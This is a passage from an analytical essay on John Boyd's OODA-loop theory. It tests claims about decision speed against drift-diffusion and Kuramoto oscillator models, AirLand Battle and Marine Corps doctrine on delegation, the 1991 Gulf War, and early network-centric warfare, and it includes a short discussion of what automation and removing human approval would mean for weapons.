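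Storr's figures also mix up how long an operation takes with how often a new one can start. A staff can plan tomorrow's operation while today's is under way, so the division can start a new operation every 24 hours even though each takes 36 from the start of planning to the end. The 36 hours determine how old the information behind an operation is by the time it ends, and the 24 hours determine how often the enemy faces something new. A force can improve one without the other, for instance by having a second staff plan every other operation, and people who speak of a "faster loop" rarely say which they mean.

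Other critics point to cases where waiting helped. Insurgents often slow a war down on purpose. Boyd's own list of successful guerrilla campaigns includes China from 1927 to 1949 and South Vietnam from 1958 to 1975. Richards mentions a 1995 study of car design that found a company could finish a design sooner by delaying its decisions, provided it never had to reopen them. Hartmann's method in the air was also to wait, watching until he was sure of surprise.

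Defenders of Boyd can answer that the tempo of raids is separate from the length of a war, since a guerrilla band may strike and vanish within minutes during a war that lasts for decades. They can also say that an irregular rhythm has to include slow stretches. Both points are reasonable, but they make the theory less useful as a guide. If acting fast and holding back can both count as getting inside the opponent's loop, a commander still has to choose between them, and the only guidance he can take from the theory is that good orientation will provide the answer.

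Boyd's theory is also hard to test. He never defined "operating inside" an opponent's loop, although Richards counts at least 24 formal definitions in one part of *Patterns of Conflict*. Richards defines it by its results: a force that produces confusion, panic and paralysis is operating inside the loop, however one draws it. This makes the theory impossible to refute, because if a fast attack fails to cause panic, one can always say that the attacker never got inside. *Speed versus Quickness* has a similar problem, because it says Boyd would have credited side A with the "quicker" loop for controlling the pace, even though B's loops were "inherently faster".

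Richards begins his case with figures from the political scientist Stephen Biddle. Since 1900, the larger force has won only about 60 per cent of the time, and the more technologically advanced force about half the time. Size and technology therefore leave much unexplained, but the figures do not show that tempo or orientation accounts for the rest. Boyd's own signs of success, such as frequent encirclements and large numbers of prisoners, do not show this either, because many soldiers are also captured when an army runs out of ammunition.

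As with the fighter pilots, a fair test must measure tempo and confusion separately from the result. For 1940, a historian could compare the German positions marked on French headquarters maps with the real ones, hour by hour, and see whether the error grew before units collapsed. He or she would also need cases where the error grew and the units held. Formal models can define "faster" precisely, but historians can tell only from records like these whether confusion caused the collapse or merely accompanied it.

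### What the theory implies for machines

The dispute over how to read Boyd matters for automation. Suppose a headquarters takes 60 minutes to respond to an event, of which it spends 10 observing, 40 orienting, 5 deciding and 5 sending out orders. If machines cut the other three steps to almost nothing, the headquarters still needs about 40 minutes to orient. Orientation might even take longer, because someone has to make sense of the extra sensor data. Halving orientation time would save as much as eliminating the other three steps. Boyd distrusted complicated equipment. He argued that complexity makes commanders prisoners of their own organisation's workings, so that they cannot adapt to what happens outside it.

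If the side with the shorter cycle wins, waiting for a person to decide is a disadvantage. Suppose two opposing weapons can each detect and identify a target in two seconds, but one fires at once and the other waits 20 seconds for a person to approve. The second weapon's cycle is 11 times as long, and the obvious way to shorten it is to remove the approval. On Osinga's and Richards's reading, those 20 seconds may be the most valuable part of the cycle if the person uses them to notice that the target is a school bus, but they are worth little if the person merely presses a button.

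Software can take over part of orientation, for example by labelling a shape in an image as a lorry. Orientation in Boyd's sense also includes working out why the lorry is there, whether it is a decoy and what the enemy is trying to do. The "implicit guidance and control" arrow in his diagram bypasses the decision step, but it starts from an orientation that feedback keeps revising, so it does not by itself justify letting a machine act without a separate decision. When programmers fix a weapon's rules before the battle, they do much of its orientation in advance. If the enemy then does something they did not foresee, nothing revises that orientation, and the weapon responds quickly to a situation that no longer exists, much as side B did.

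Boyd's theory is also a poor guide to fighting against machines. "Machines do not fight wars", he told a newspaper in 1981. "People fight wars." An opponent can deceive or overload a machine, but the last steps of Boyd's argument depend on fear and mistrust, which software doesn't feel. A faster automatic weapon might still beat a slower one by shooting first, but that would be a much simpler advantage than the one Boyd described.

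## When deciding faster pays

Boyd never worked out how much a faster cycle is worth. The simplest calculation compares only cycle times. If Blue's decision cycle takes b minutes and Red's takes r, Blue completes r/b cycles while Red completes one. If Blue takes 20 minutes and Red takes 60, Blue has acted three times by the time Red acts on what it saw at the start. If Blue takes 55 minutes instead, it gains only one extra action every 11 hours.

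The number of actions Blue takes matters only if they change the situation enough to make Red's picture of it wrong. A battery that shells an empty field three times, for example, completes three cycles but achieves nothing. If each action has an independent 50 per cent chance of making Red's picture wrong, three actions will do so 88 per cent of the time. If the chance is 5 per cent, three actions will do so only 14 per cent of the time.

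Blue can raise the ratio by shortening its own loop or lengthening Red's, and *Analysis of OODA Loop based on Adversarial for Complex Game Environments* (2022) recommends both. The ratio rises to six if Blue cuts its own loop to ten minutes or jams Red's radios so that Red needs two hours, but jamming leaves Blue its full 20 minutes to think.

### Speed against accuracy

Those minutes matter because people often decide faster by collecting less evidence, and so make more mistakes. Psychologists describe this with the *drift-diffusion model*. For example, a radar operator must decide whether an aircraft is hostile. Each new reading adds to a running total, which starts at zero. On average the readings push the total towards the right answer at a rate m, the drift, but random noise of strength s pushes it back and forth. The operator decides when the total reaches a threshold, +a for one answer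 or −a for the other. If noise carries the total to the wrong threshold first, the operator decides wrongly.

Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, describe this as the best possible procedure for choosing between two options, because no other is faster at the same accuracy. Any errors in the following example therefore come from noise and haste rather than from a clumsy method. The standard formulas are:

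error rate = 1/(1 + exp(2ma/s²))

mean time = (a/m) × tanh(ma/s²)

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in brackets grows. Let m and s both equal 1. A careful operator with a threshold of 1 takes 0.76 units of time on average and is wrong 12 per cent of the time. A quick operator who halves the threshold to 0.5 takes 0.23 units but is wrong 27 per cent of the time.

Whether the quick operator does better depends on the penalty for a mistake. The table shows the average net gain per unit of time, assuming that a correct decision earns one point and each decision begins as soon as the last one ends.

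| Cost of an error, in points | Quick operator | Careful operator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 5 | −2.66 | 0.37 |

The quick operator does better only when the loss from an error is less than about twice the gain from a correct decision. The values of m, s and a are invented for illustration, and different values would move the break-even point.

The table also assumes that acting takes no time. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) divides accuracy by the decision time plus the delay before the next decision, and a delay greatly reduces the advantage of deciding quickly. If carrying out each decision takes one unit, the quick operator wins only while the penalty for an error is less than about 0.6 points. If it takes more than 2.4 units, about three times as long as the careful operator spends deciding, the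 careful operator wins even with no penalty for errors. A division whose staff save an hour by guessing, but which needs a day to carry out an order, is roughly in this second situation. A pilot whose aircraft responds at once is much closer to the conditions in the table.

Better evidence also makes decisions faster. If a new sensor doubles the drift to 2, an operator with the lower threshold decides in 0.19 units, four times as fast as the careful operator did before, with the same 12 per cent error rate. To assess a claim that a system "speeds up decisions", readers therefore need to know whether it supplies better evidence or lets people act on less of it.

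### Decision cycles as oscillators

The operator in this example has no opponent. To model two sides at once, Alexander Kalloniatis and colleagues at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group borrowed the Kuramoto model, which physicists use to describe how oscillators fall into step, as an audience does when its applause becomes rhythmic. In their version, usually called the Boyd-Kuramoto model, each agent's place in its decision cycle is an angle, or *phase*, and one full turn is one complete cycle. Kalloniatis and Zuparic (2015), in *Fixed points and stability in the two-network frustrated Kuramoto model*, write the speed at which Blue agent i moves through its cycle as:

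dβᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + σ Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ sin(βⱼ − βᵢ) + ζ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ sin(ρⱼ + φ − βᵢ)

βᵢ is the agent's phase, and ωᵢ is the speed at which that phase would advance if the agent were left alone. The middle term pulls the agent's phase towards the phases of the Blue agents it is linked to. Bᵢⱼ is 1 where a link exists and 0 elsewhere, and σ is the strength of the pull. The last term, with strength ζ, pulls the agent towards a point φ ahead of the Red agents it is linked to, whose phases are ρⱼ. Red's agents follow a matching equation with their own target lead, ψ.

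In this model, a side gains nothing by getting a full cycle ahead of its opponent, because the sine function repeats after every full turn. Kalloniatis and Zuparic intended this, arguing that the two sides would otherwise run in increasingly disconnected cycles. Counting cycles by the clock implies the opposite, because each extra cycle is then an extra action.

### Aiming too far ahead

Their main example has 21 agents on each side, of whom 16 face an opponent. Blue is a hierarchy with strong internal pulls and Red a random network with weak ones. Left alone, Red would be slightly faster, with an average speed of 0.551 against Blue's 0.503. Red tries only to stay level (ψ = 0), while Blue aims for a lead of φ. If each side stays in step internally, the gap α between their average phases follows the equation

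dα/dt = −0.048 + k sin(φ − α) − k sin α

where k is about 0.3. The first number is Red's small advantage in natural speed. Blue's pull tries to widen the gap to φ, and Red's equally strong pull tries to close it, so the gap settles at a little under half of what Blue wanted.

Blue does best when it aims about 41 per cent of a cycle ahead, which gives it an actual lead of about a sixth of a cycle. If it aims further, the lead shrinks. As the intended lead approaches half a cycle, the two pulls increasingly cancel each other out, until they are too weak to offset even Red's small advantage in speed. In the simulations this happened when Blue aimed just over 47 per cent of a cycle ahead. Blue then fell a full cycle behind Red, held a steady position for a while and slipped again. Its internal coordination barely suffered, so its agents were falling behind more or less together.

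A side can also lose its own coordination, as another run of the model showed. Both sides aimed an eighth of a cycle ahead, and Kalloniatis and Zuparic gradually strengthened the pull between opponents. Red's 16 engaged agents locked on to their Blue opponents and drifted away from the five Red agents that had none. Once the pull between opponents passed 4.2, more than eight times the pull between Red's own agents, those five also began to fall out of step with one another. Blue held together because its internal pull was 16 times as strong as Red's, but by then its lead over the engaged Red agents had almost disappeared. The equations treat the two sides alike, so Blue would run the same risk if its members responded much more strongly to the enemy than to each other.

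A third party can also benefit. *Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators* (Zuparic, Angelova and colleagues, 2020) adds a Green population that does not try to get ahead of anyone. Its historical example is Western forces, the Taliban and Afghan society after 2001. When Blue tried to stay too far ahead of Red, Green ended up ahead of Blue.

The newest work on such networks concerns influence more than combat. *Stochastic Non-Linear Influence in Synchronisation Dynamics* (Gallant, Roberts and Kalloniatis, 2026) models an outsider who nudges a network of 300 agents, at random strengths, towards a different pace. The outsider can shift the agents if that pace is closer to their own. If it is too far away, they stay in step with one another and the outsider has no lasting effect. If opponents behaved like this and a force acted much too fast for them, they might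 carry on as before, like a garrison with orders to hold.

Another way to disturb a network is to give it small, repeated nudges, each calculated to have the greatest effect. Nagahama, Miyazato and Takemoto found that these nudges can break up synchrony far more than their size would suggest, and *Analytical foundation for adversarial synchronization control in oscillator networks* (2026) analyses the method mathematically. The method needs continuous access to the network's state, but an army would rarely know how far each enemy officer had got with a decision.

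### Choosing a lead in a fight

In 2018 Kalloniatis and two co-authors turned the model into a game in which each side chooses how far ahead to aim. They looked for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium depended only on the steady state the two sides would settle into, and many details of the networks mattered less than the researchers had expected.

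*Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Decision Making in a Complex Sociophysical System* (Cullen, Alpcan and Kalloniatis, 2023) added combat losses. Each side has 100 agents that can pass resources to one another, and an agent that runs out stops deciding and fighting. Each side picks one of four target leads at four moments, which makes 65,536 possible games. When Blue fought through its best-connected agents and Red through its least-connected ones, changing the target lead could not make up for Red's weaker position. Such changes mattered more when neither side had that advantage. Cullen and colleagues call changing the target lead "agility", but this differs from deciding faster, because every agent in their model had the same natural decision speed. Their results also come from a single network, and they leave larger samples to future work.

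The researchers built the advantage of a lead into this game. An agent does the most damage when it is a quarter of a cycle ahead of its target, half as much when they are level, and none when it is a quarter of a cycle behind. Similarly, *Mathematical modelling of decision cycles in a competitive environment with neutral parties* (2022) makes a population more effective when it is up to half a cycle ahead. Because these models assume Boyd's claim that being ahead wins, they are not evidence for it, but they are useful for working out how hard a lead is to hold and what else affects the outcome.

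Whether headquarters behave like oscillators is a separate question. Dekker (2017), in *C2 and the Kuramoto Model*, tested a related idea in a simulated battle, where eight infantry vehicles had to cross ground held by 40 enemy units. On average, 5.46 vehicles got through when several independent paths connected the force's communication network, and 4.42 when the loss of one node could split it. Networks that synchronised well in the Kuramoto model also tended to agree better on a plan in the battle. But in his version the difference between two angles represents disagreement between plans, and Dekker points out that his results do not carry over to angles that represent places in an OODA loop. He tested one simulation against another, so even his version lacks evidence from real units.

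Dekker also warns against artefacts, properties of a model that correspond to nothing in reality. Blue's sudden loss of its lead near half a cycle may be one. On a circle, half a cycle ahead is the same as half a cycle behind, but an army that acts 12 hours before its enemy is not also 12 hours late. The more general result, that a side gets a smaller lead than it aims for because its opponent pulls the other way, depends less on the shape of the sine curve and is easier to believe.

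### Errors, deception and shared losses

Average gain per unit of time is a sensible measure only if the decision-maker can continue after a mistake. If the first error ends everything, then with the numbers used earlier, the careful operator makes 7.4 correct decisions on average before that happens, and the quick one only 2.7. The quick operator did better in the table by making many more decisions, which helps little if they may not survive the first bad one. In all the Boyd-Kuramoto equations described here, an agent can be early or late in its cycle, but it can't misread what it sees or make a mistaken decision.

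That also leaves out deception. In the drift-diffusion model, an enemy who plants convincing false evidence reverses the drift, so the readings point to the wrong answer. The careful operator is then wrong 88 per cent of the time and the quick one 73 per cent, because collecting more false evidence makes a person surer of the wrong answer. Waiting helps if the operator uses the extra time to check an independent source, as American officers did during the false missile alarm of June 1980.

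Cullen and colleagues' game scores each side by its remaining resources minus its opponent's, so one side's gain is the other's loss, and losses that both sides share cancel out. If two equal sides each destroy nine tenths of the other's resources, both score zero, as they would if they had never fought. A nuclear war that started by mistake and ruined both countries equally would also count as a draw.

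## Tempo through delegation in AirLand Battle and Marine Corps doctrine

In the 1970s the US Army expected its next major war to begin with a Soviet attack on West Germany, where it would be outnumbered in troops and tanks. Soviet commanders planned to attack in *echelons*, or successive waves. The first divisions would wear down the defenders, and fresh ones would then break through. Even if NATO won the opening battle, it could lose the war if it had too few forces left to fight the next wave.

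General William DePuy and his staff put winning "the first battle of the next war" above everything else in the 1976 edition of *FM 100-5*, the US Army's main manual on how to fight. Their method became known as Active Defense. Anti-tank weapons would thin out the attackers at long range, while commanders moved lightly engaged units sideways to wherever the Soviets made their main effort. Critics thought this defence too shallow. It had few reserves, and it left the Soviet follow-on divisions free to join the battle when and where they chose. William Lind, a Senate aide, complained in *Military Review* in 1977 that the Army was relying on attrition (wearing an enemy down with firepower), a method that normally favours the larger army.

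General Donn Starry took over DePuy's command in 1977, after leading an American corps in Germany. In a 1981 article, which the Dupuy Institute's *Extending the Battlefield* (2017) summarises, he called striking deep behind the front "an absolute necessity to winning". He also wanted commanders to closely coordinate the timing of these strikes with the fighting at the front. His argument became the core of AirLand Battle, the doctrine the Army adopted in August 1982.

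### The four tenets

The US Army's *Operations* (1982), the new edition of FM 100-5, based AirLand Battle on initiative, depth, agility and synchronization. Initiative meant forcing the enemy to fight on American terms. It required junior commanders to depart from the expected course of a battle when they saw an opportunity, and their superiors to support them when they took risks.

*Agility* meant repeatedly acting faster than the enemy, so that each time he began to counter one move, another upset his plan. The Army expected his responses to become piecemeal and then to fail, which is close to Boyd's account of disorientation. Agility required leaders who would decide on imperfect information. The Army warned them that asking for more detail than they needed would hold up urgent reports.

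*Depth* covered time and resources as well as distance. Commanders had to keep reserves, fight across the whole battlefield, and know how long each side's units took to move. *Synchronization* meant making every unit's actions serve one plan, so that no effort was wasted.

The Army also measured speed relative to the enemy, judging a command system by whether it worked "more efficiently and more quickly than the enemy's". A commander had to learn what was going on, decide what to do, issue orders and keep track of the battle. These steps form a decision cycle, though the Army did not call them one.

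The 1986 edition of the US Army's *FM 100-5* kept all four tenets. In it, the Army told leaders even more plainly to risk acting without complete information, because the opportunity would be gone by the time they had it. *Agility* still depended on much besides quick decisions. According to a passage from the same edition, reproduced in *American and Joint Origins of Operational Depth*, an attack's momentum depends on reserves, air protection, reconnaissance well ahead of the troops and supplies moved forward in time.

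### How striking the second echelon buys time

The US Army wanted to delay the follow-on divisions because it had too few long-range weapons to expect to destroy them. Suppose that a Soviet division reaches the American line at noon, a second is 12 hours behind it, and the defenders need 18 hours to beat the first. They would face both from midnight. If aircraft destroy two bridges and delay the second division by ten hours, it arrives at ten the next morning, four hours after the defenders have beaten the first. Even if the aircraft hit very few tanks, the defenders can fight one division at a time and have four hours in between to prepare or counter-attack. The Army called such a period a "window of opportunity".

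The defenders in this example gain relative speed by slowing the enemy down, as Blue did in the earlier example when it jammed Red's radios. They decide no faster than before, but they have to decide earlier. The Army wanted a corps to watch enemy forces up to 96 hours away from the battle and to be able to attack those within 72 hours of it. A division was to watch forces up to 72 hours away and attack those within 24. Staff officers drew up "event templates", lists of what the enemy would probably do between seven days and one hour before an attack, and compared them with incoming reports. The Army warned that the doctrinal templates behind this work could contain significant errors and that the enemy could exploit them to deceive.

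The window also depended on an attack in the expected form. Some analysts in the 1980s thought the Soviets would more likely put most of their force into a single large first echelon, to win before NATO could use nuclear weapons or bring in reinforcements. Others pointed to the operational manoeuvre group, a force meant to push deep behind NATO's front early in the battle. In either case, aircraft sent against a distant second echelon would have been away from the decisive fighting.

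### The Marine Corps route

Lind went on to work for Senator Gary Hart and took Boyd's ideas to Marine officers, including Michael Wyly, who taught tactics at the Marine base at Quantico and had Boyd lecture there. In his *Maneuver Warfare Handbook* (1985), Lind defined manoeuvre as "Boyd Cycling the enemy", by which he meant being consistently faster until the enemy could no longer fight as an organised force. General Alfred Gray encouraged these ideas in the division he commanded in the early 1980s. After he became head of the Marine Corps in 1987, he had Captain John Schmitt write them up as a short manual, FMFM 1 *Warfighting*.

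In that 1989 manual, the U.S. Marine Corps said that "speed is a weapon" and defined tempo as speed over time, "the consistent ability to operate fast", as distinct from velocity, which is speed over distance. A note on Boyd gave the popular version of his theory and added that the faster side's advantage grows with every cycle. But the Marine Corps accepted that no force can keep up a high tempo indefinitely, and expected combat to alternate between fast and slow. It also conceded that manoeuvre done badly is more likely than attrition to end in catastrophe.

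Some Marines were not persuaded by FMFM 1. Lloyd, in *Our Warfighting Philosophy*, joked that in another society the book might have been called "The Thoughts of Chairman Gray". Knobel (1993), in *Revise FMFM 1, Warfighting*, reported that criticism continued four years later. Wyly, in *At the Forefront of Tactical Thought*, welcomed the calls for revision because he had feared that Marines would come to treat the manual as sacred. He still thought it had made valuable changes, including expecting subordinates to act without waiting for orders and putting speed ahead of control.

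Schmitt also drafted the 1997 replacement, MCDP 1, which the Marine Corps still listed as current in 2024. General Charles Krulak, who issued it, wanted to clarify commander's intent and other ideas without changing the message. Price quotes him saying that Marines had learned from Boyd about "compressing time, using time as an ally".

### What delegation saves

Both services hoped to save time mainly by using commander's intent to shorten the path between the person who sees something and the person who decides what to do about it. The U.S. Marine Corps divided a mission into a task and the reason for it, and gave priority to the reason because it stays valid for longer. A lieutenant who is ordered only to take a hill won't know what to do next if he finds it empty. If he knows that he is taking it to stop the enemy from shelling a river crossing, and he sees guns on the next hill, he can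 go there instead. Marines were expected to know the intent of the commander two levels above them. An intent such as "defeat the enemy" would not do, because a subordinate already knows that.

Suppose a captain comes across an undefended bridge that his orders do not mention. To ask permission, he reports to his battalion, which reports to its brigade, which reports to the division. Each step takes ten minutes, because someone has to write the message, send it and wait for a busy officer to read it. The division commander takes 20 minutes to decide, and his answer takes another 30 to come back down, so it reaches the captain 80 minutes after he asked. If the captain decides for himself, he might need ten minutes. Enemy engineers who arrive to blow up the bridge after 45 minutes will stop him only if he waits for permission.

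Messages can also be lost or garbled. If the chance of this is one in ten at each of the six steps, the exchange succeeds only 53 per cent of the time. The US Army expected jamming and the loss of headquarters to make this worse, so it wanted subordinates to be able to act when they could not reach anyone.

A division commander's time is also limited. If each of his 40 companies sends him one such question every four hours, he receives ten an hour. At 20 minutes each, they require 200 minutes of his time every hour, so the queue keeps growing. With faster radios, messages would travel faster, but the queue would remain. Delegation avoids it because captains can make those decisions in parallel.

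The division commander knows things that the captain does not, such as whether the bridge is due to be hit by an air strike in an hour. Suppose the commander would be right 90 per cent of the time and the captain 70 per cent, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the bridge will still be available when permission arrives. A correct decision gains one point, and a missed chance gains none. If mistakes lose no points, the captain averages 0.70 points by acting and 0.45 by asking. If a mistake loses one point, both choices average 0.40. If it loses three, acting loses 0.20 on average and asking gains 0.30.

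Now suppose that training and a clear intent raise the captain's accuracy to 85 per cent. Even if a mistake loses three points, he gains 0.40 on average by acting, which is better than asking. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why neither service could simply tell junior officers to stop asking. Delegation is worthwhile when those officers' judgement is good enough given how serious their mistakes could be. The U.S. Marine Corps acknowledged that a decentralised force needs competent leaders at every level, while a centralised force needs, in theory, only one competent commander. The leaders in a decentralised force also need to have worked together long enough to understand one another from a few words.

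### The German precedent

American reformers took their model from the German army, whose version of command by intent is usually called *Auftragstaktik*. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff from 1857 to 1888, commanded armies too large and too widely spread to direct in detail, so he expected his officers to use their own judgement. The results were not always what he wanted. At Spicheren in August 1870, a Prussian division attacked a strong French position without orders because its commander thought the French were leaving. Neighbouring units heard the guns and marched to help. The Prussians won, but they lost more men than the French and spoiled Moltke's plan to trap a larger force.

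Historians disagree about how well this tradition fits the use Americans made of it. Hughes (1986), in *Abuses of German Military History*, accuses the reformers of taking German terms out of context. Citino (2005), in *The German Way of War*, points out that German officers seldom used the word *Auftragstaktik* and instead spoke of the independence of subordinate commanders. He considers that independence real and old, but in *Death of the Wehrmacht* (2007) he describes its collapse in 1942, when radio allowed Hitler and the high command to interfere with generals hundreds of miles away. German superiors could already be as controlling as any others in 1940, when they halted the tanks outside Dunkirk.

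Some of the evidence the Americans drew on came from two former generals of Hitler's army, Hermann Balck and Friedrich von Mellenthin, who had reason to praise their own profession and to blame Hitler for its defeats. In 1980 they discussed the defence of Germany with DePuy and other senior American officers, and played through a Soviet attack on a map. They knew a great deal about fighting Soviet tanks while outnumbered. Germany lost both world wars despite its command methods, mostly for reasons beyond the control of junior officers. Those methods may well have helped German units to win battles, but the units also had officers with unusually long and uniform training, which American officers could not acquire from a manual.

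### Waiting for everyone else

Synchronization is in tension with the other three tenets because units that have to act together must wait for one another, but the wait can be worthwhile. The U.S. Marine Corps gives the example of a machine gun that pins an enemy down while a grenade launcher fires at him. If he stays, the grenades hit him, and if he runs, the machine gun does. If the weapons fired ten minutes apart, he could deal with each in turn.

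Synchronisation becomes harder as more units take part. If five units each have an 80 per cent chance of being ready on time, all five will be ready only about a third of the time. Otherwise, the commander must wait for the late units or attack without them. Boyd disliked the tenet of synchronisation for this reason. According to Coram's biography *Boyd* (2002), he objected that one can synchronise watches but not people.

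The US Army's partial answer was that synchronization meant more than coordinated timing, and that each unit's actions should follow from its understanding of the higher commander's concept. Two captains who know that their colonel wants to cut a road can support each other without a timetable. Advocates of military networks later called something similar self-synchronization. But neither captain can work out from the colonel's purpose when friendly shells will stop landing on the ridge in front of him. Artillery, air strikes and the passage of one unit through another need fixed times or a reliable radio link. AirLand Battle relied heavily on all of these, especially deep strikes, so it could never be as decentralised as its pages on initiative suggest.

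### The ground campaign of 1991

Both doctrines faced their first large test on 24 February 1991, when an American-led coalition attacked the Iraqi army in and around Kuwait after 38 days of bombing. Two Marine divisions drove straight into Kuwait. The Army's VII Corps was to swing in from the west and destroy the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. The Marines broke through so quickly that General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, launched VII Corps' attack about 15 hours early.

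Gordon and Trainor (1995), in *The Generals' War*, argue that the Marines' success harmed the larger plan because they pushed the Iraqis out of Kuwait before VII Corps could cut off their retreat. The corps commander, Frederick Franks, stopped much of his force on the first night because he wanted his divisions to hit the Republican Guard together and feared that they would shoot at one another in the dark. Schwarzkopf complained about the delay, and a substantial part of the Guard escaped, helped by an early ceasefire. But Franks's fear was reasonable, since friendly fire killed 35 of the roughly 150 Americans who died in action in the war. Schwarzkopf could have cited the FM 100-5 tenet of agility in his support, and Franks could have cited synchronization.

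One good example of delegation at a lower level came on 26 February, when Captain H. R. McMaster's cavalry troop ran into a Republican Guard position near a map line called 73 Easting. His orders set a limit of advance just short of that line. He drove past the limit because stopping would have given the Iraqis time to recover, and his troop destroyed dozens of armoured vehicles in 23 minutes without losing one. He told his superiors what he was doing and did not wait for an answer, which is almost exactly what the Marine Corps had asked of its own officers.

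The coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a twentieth of the German rate in Poland and France in 1939–40. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), Stephen Biddle, the political scientist whose figures Richards used in defending Boyd, argued that neither technology nor Iraqi weakness alone could explain such low losses. Iraqi crews had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, which gave away their positions and gave little protection. They also posted too few lookouts and shot badly. American crews could exploit these mistakes because they had thermal sights that worked through dust and darkness, and guns that hit at long range. In simulations of 73 Easting, American losses rose sharply when Biddle corrected the Iraqi errors or removed the American technology.

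Biddle's explanation gives tempo a smaller role. Several Republican Guard units understood roughly what was happening, turned to face the flank attack, and fought it. They lost anyway because the Americans saw them first and fired accurately. This resembles Hartmann's method in the air more than the panic and paralysis described in maneuver theory. Speed may have mattered more elsewhere, such as among the thousands of conscripts who surrendered in Kuwait, but they had also endured more than five weeks of bombing.

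Biddle's conclusion relies partly on a simulation of one battle, which leaves uncertain how much each cause contributed. The campaign shows that American units could carry out large, fast movements and that officers sometimes used the freedom their doctrine gave them. It is weak evidence of whether delegation would have beaten a capable opponent. The coalition had six months to prepare, controlled the air, and met few of the broken radio links that the Army had expected in Germany. When Franks turned his corps towards the Republican Guard, he used one of several contingency plans that his staff had written before the attack.

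### The critics of maneuver warfare

In *Maneuver, Mobile Defense, and the NATO Central Front*, Mearsheimer (1981) made an early and influential case against the reformers. He thought their proposals vague, and dangerous for an alliance with little ground to give up. If NATO let Soviet columns through so that it could strike their flanks, and the counterattack failed, it would have no second line to fall back on. Lind and his allies could answer that by manoeuvre they meant acting faster than the enemy, which a force defending a fixed line could also do. This answers the charge that they wanted to trade away West German territory, but it makes their advice less specific, since it no longer covers where a general should put his divisions.

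A second complaint concerned history. In *Maneuver Warfare Reconsidered*, Bolger (1993) argued that the reformers had invented an opponent, the plodding "attritionist", and had classified past battles to suit their argument. The complaint has some merit, because the U.S. Marine Corps described attrition in terms few generals would apply to their own methods. But the Corps also wrote that attrition and manoeuvre can coexist. It gave the example of the Pacific war, in which American forces bypassed many Japanese-held islands (manoeuvre) and took others in grinding frontal battles (attrition).

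The American forces have also become less convinced that faster is better. According to joint planning doctrine quoted by Price, commanders may sometimes do better at a slower pace.

None of these objections shows that delegation is a mistake. A force can leave decisions to captains while fighting a slow war of attrition, and Soviet planners hoped to move very fast under tight central control. Maneuver warfare combined the claim that speed wins with the claim that delegation produces speed. The claim about delegation is much easier to support, because observers can test it by timing decisions and checking radio logs.

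### What a subordinate could do with an order

Delegation saved time by reducing the need to send reports and orders up and down the chain of command. In the bridge example, someone still spent ten minutes looking at the bridge and thinking about it, and that person was often better placed to judge than the general. Delegation therefore did not reduce the time available for a person to check a decision.

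The US Army required a subordinate whose orders no longer fitted the situation to tell his commander and propose an alternative. If he could not reach his commander, he was to act as he knew the commander would and report as soon as possible. He could take an informed risk without asking, but he needed approval for a gamble, which the Army defined as trusting to chance without information or control. He could hold his fire if he saw refugees on a bridge, or reinterpret a task that had stopped making sense. If an order was plainly unlawful, he had a duty to refuse it. A statement of intent saves time in this doctrine because the person reading it can notice when the words no longer match the purpose, a condition that bears on later writers' idea of giving a commander's intent to machines.

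In 1989, the U.S. Marine Corps wrote that technology "cannot and should not attempt to eliminate man from the process of waging war". It also wrote that it could not justify equipment that let commanders over-control their units. Its main concern was that generals with too many radios would do this.

Both services set limits on delegation. The 1982 manual described nuclear weapons as particularly effective against follow-on divisions and predicted that nuclear strikes would shorten decisive battles from days to hours. Staffs were to prepare "packages" of nuclear weapons in advance so that they could act quickly once they had permission. But that permission had to come from the national command authorities, meaning the president and the secretary of defense, however fast the battle was moving.

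## Speed through networks

The Marine Corps worried in 1989 that generals with too many radios would over-control their units. Within ten years, other officers were arguing that a force could decide faster if every unit could exchange data with every other. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a technical adviser on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, made the case in the January 1998 issue of *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute. They argued for a shift from what they called platform-centric warfare, in which the crew of a ship, aircraft or tank acts mainly on data from its own instruments, to *network-centric warfare*, in which it also uses data from everyone else's.

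Alberts, Garstka and Stein expanded the idea into a book, *Network Centric Warfare*, in 1999. Cebrowski later ran the Office of Force Transformation, a Pentagon office for modernising the armed services, which restated the theory in *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare* in 2005. Much of the network did not exist yet. In 2003, Route Fifty's *DOD's grand plan* reported that a real-time picture of the battlefield that all the services could share was still a decade or more away.

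### From linked sensors to lock-out

According to the theory, networking makes units share more information, which gives them a better common understanding of the situation. That understanding would then let them coordinate among themselves and decide sooner, making them far more effective. This is the version that the Defense Department gave Congress in 2001, as summarised by AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications.

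The first step is sound engineering. A single heat sensor can measure a missile's direction but not its distance. A second sensor some distance away provides another line of sight, and the missile is where the two lines cross. Alberts and colleagues also describe a Navy system that combined data from several radars to track targets more accurately and continuously than any single radar could.

*Shared awareness* means that different units understand the situation in the same way. Showing them all the same map does not guarantee this, because people interpret what they see through their own experience. One officer may take a column of lorries for an attack while another takes it for refugees.

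*Self-synchronization* means that units coordinate with each other without waiting for a headquarters. It requires at least two well-connected units, shared awareness, rules that describe the desired result, and something useful one unit can do for the other. Fuel supply is one of Alberts and colleagues' examples. Suppose tanks run dry after eight hours and a supply convoy takes three hours to reach them. If a crew asks for fuel in the seventh hour and an officer takes until the eighth to approve the request, the tanks sit empty for three hours. If the supply unit can read the tanks' fuel gauges remotely and has a rule to set out when three hours' fuel remains, the convoy arrives just in time. But a rule written in advance may send the convoy down a road the enemy has since cut.

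Writers used *speed of command* in two ways. Alberts and colleagues used it to mean the time a force takes to understand a situation, compare options, choose one and issue orders, which is most of a decision cycle. *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age* defines it as turning a superior information position into action. Under the second definition, the force must have better information than the enemy. A headquarters that reacts to a false report within two minutes is fast in the first sense but shows no speed of command in the second. The second definition therefore makes it hard to discuss the danger of fast mistakes.

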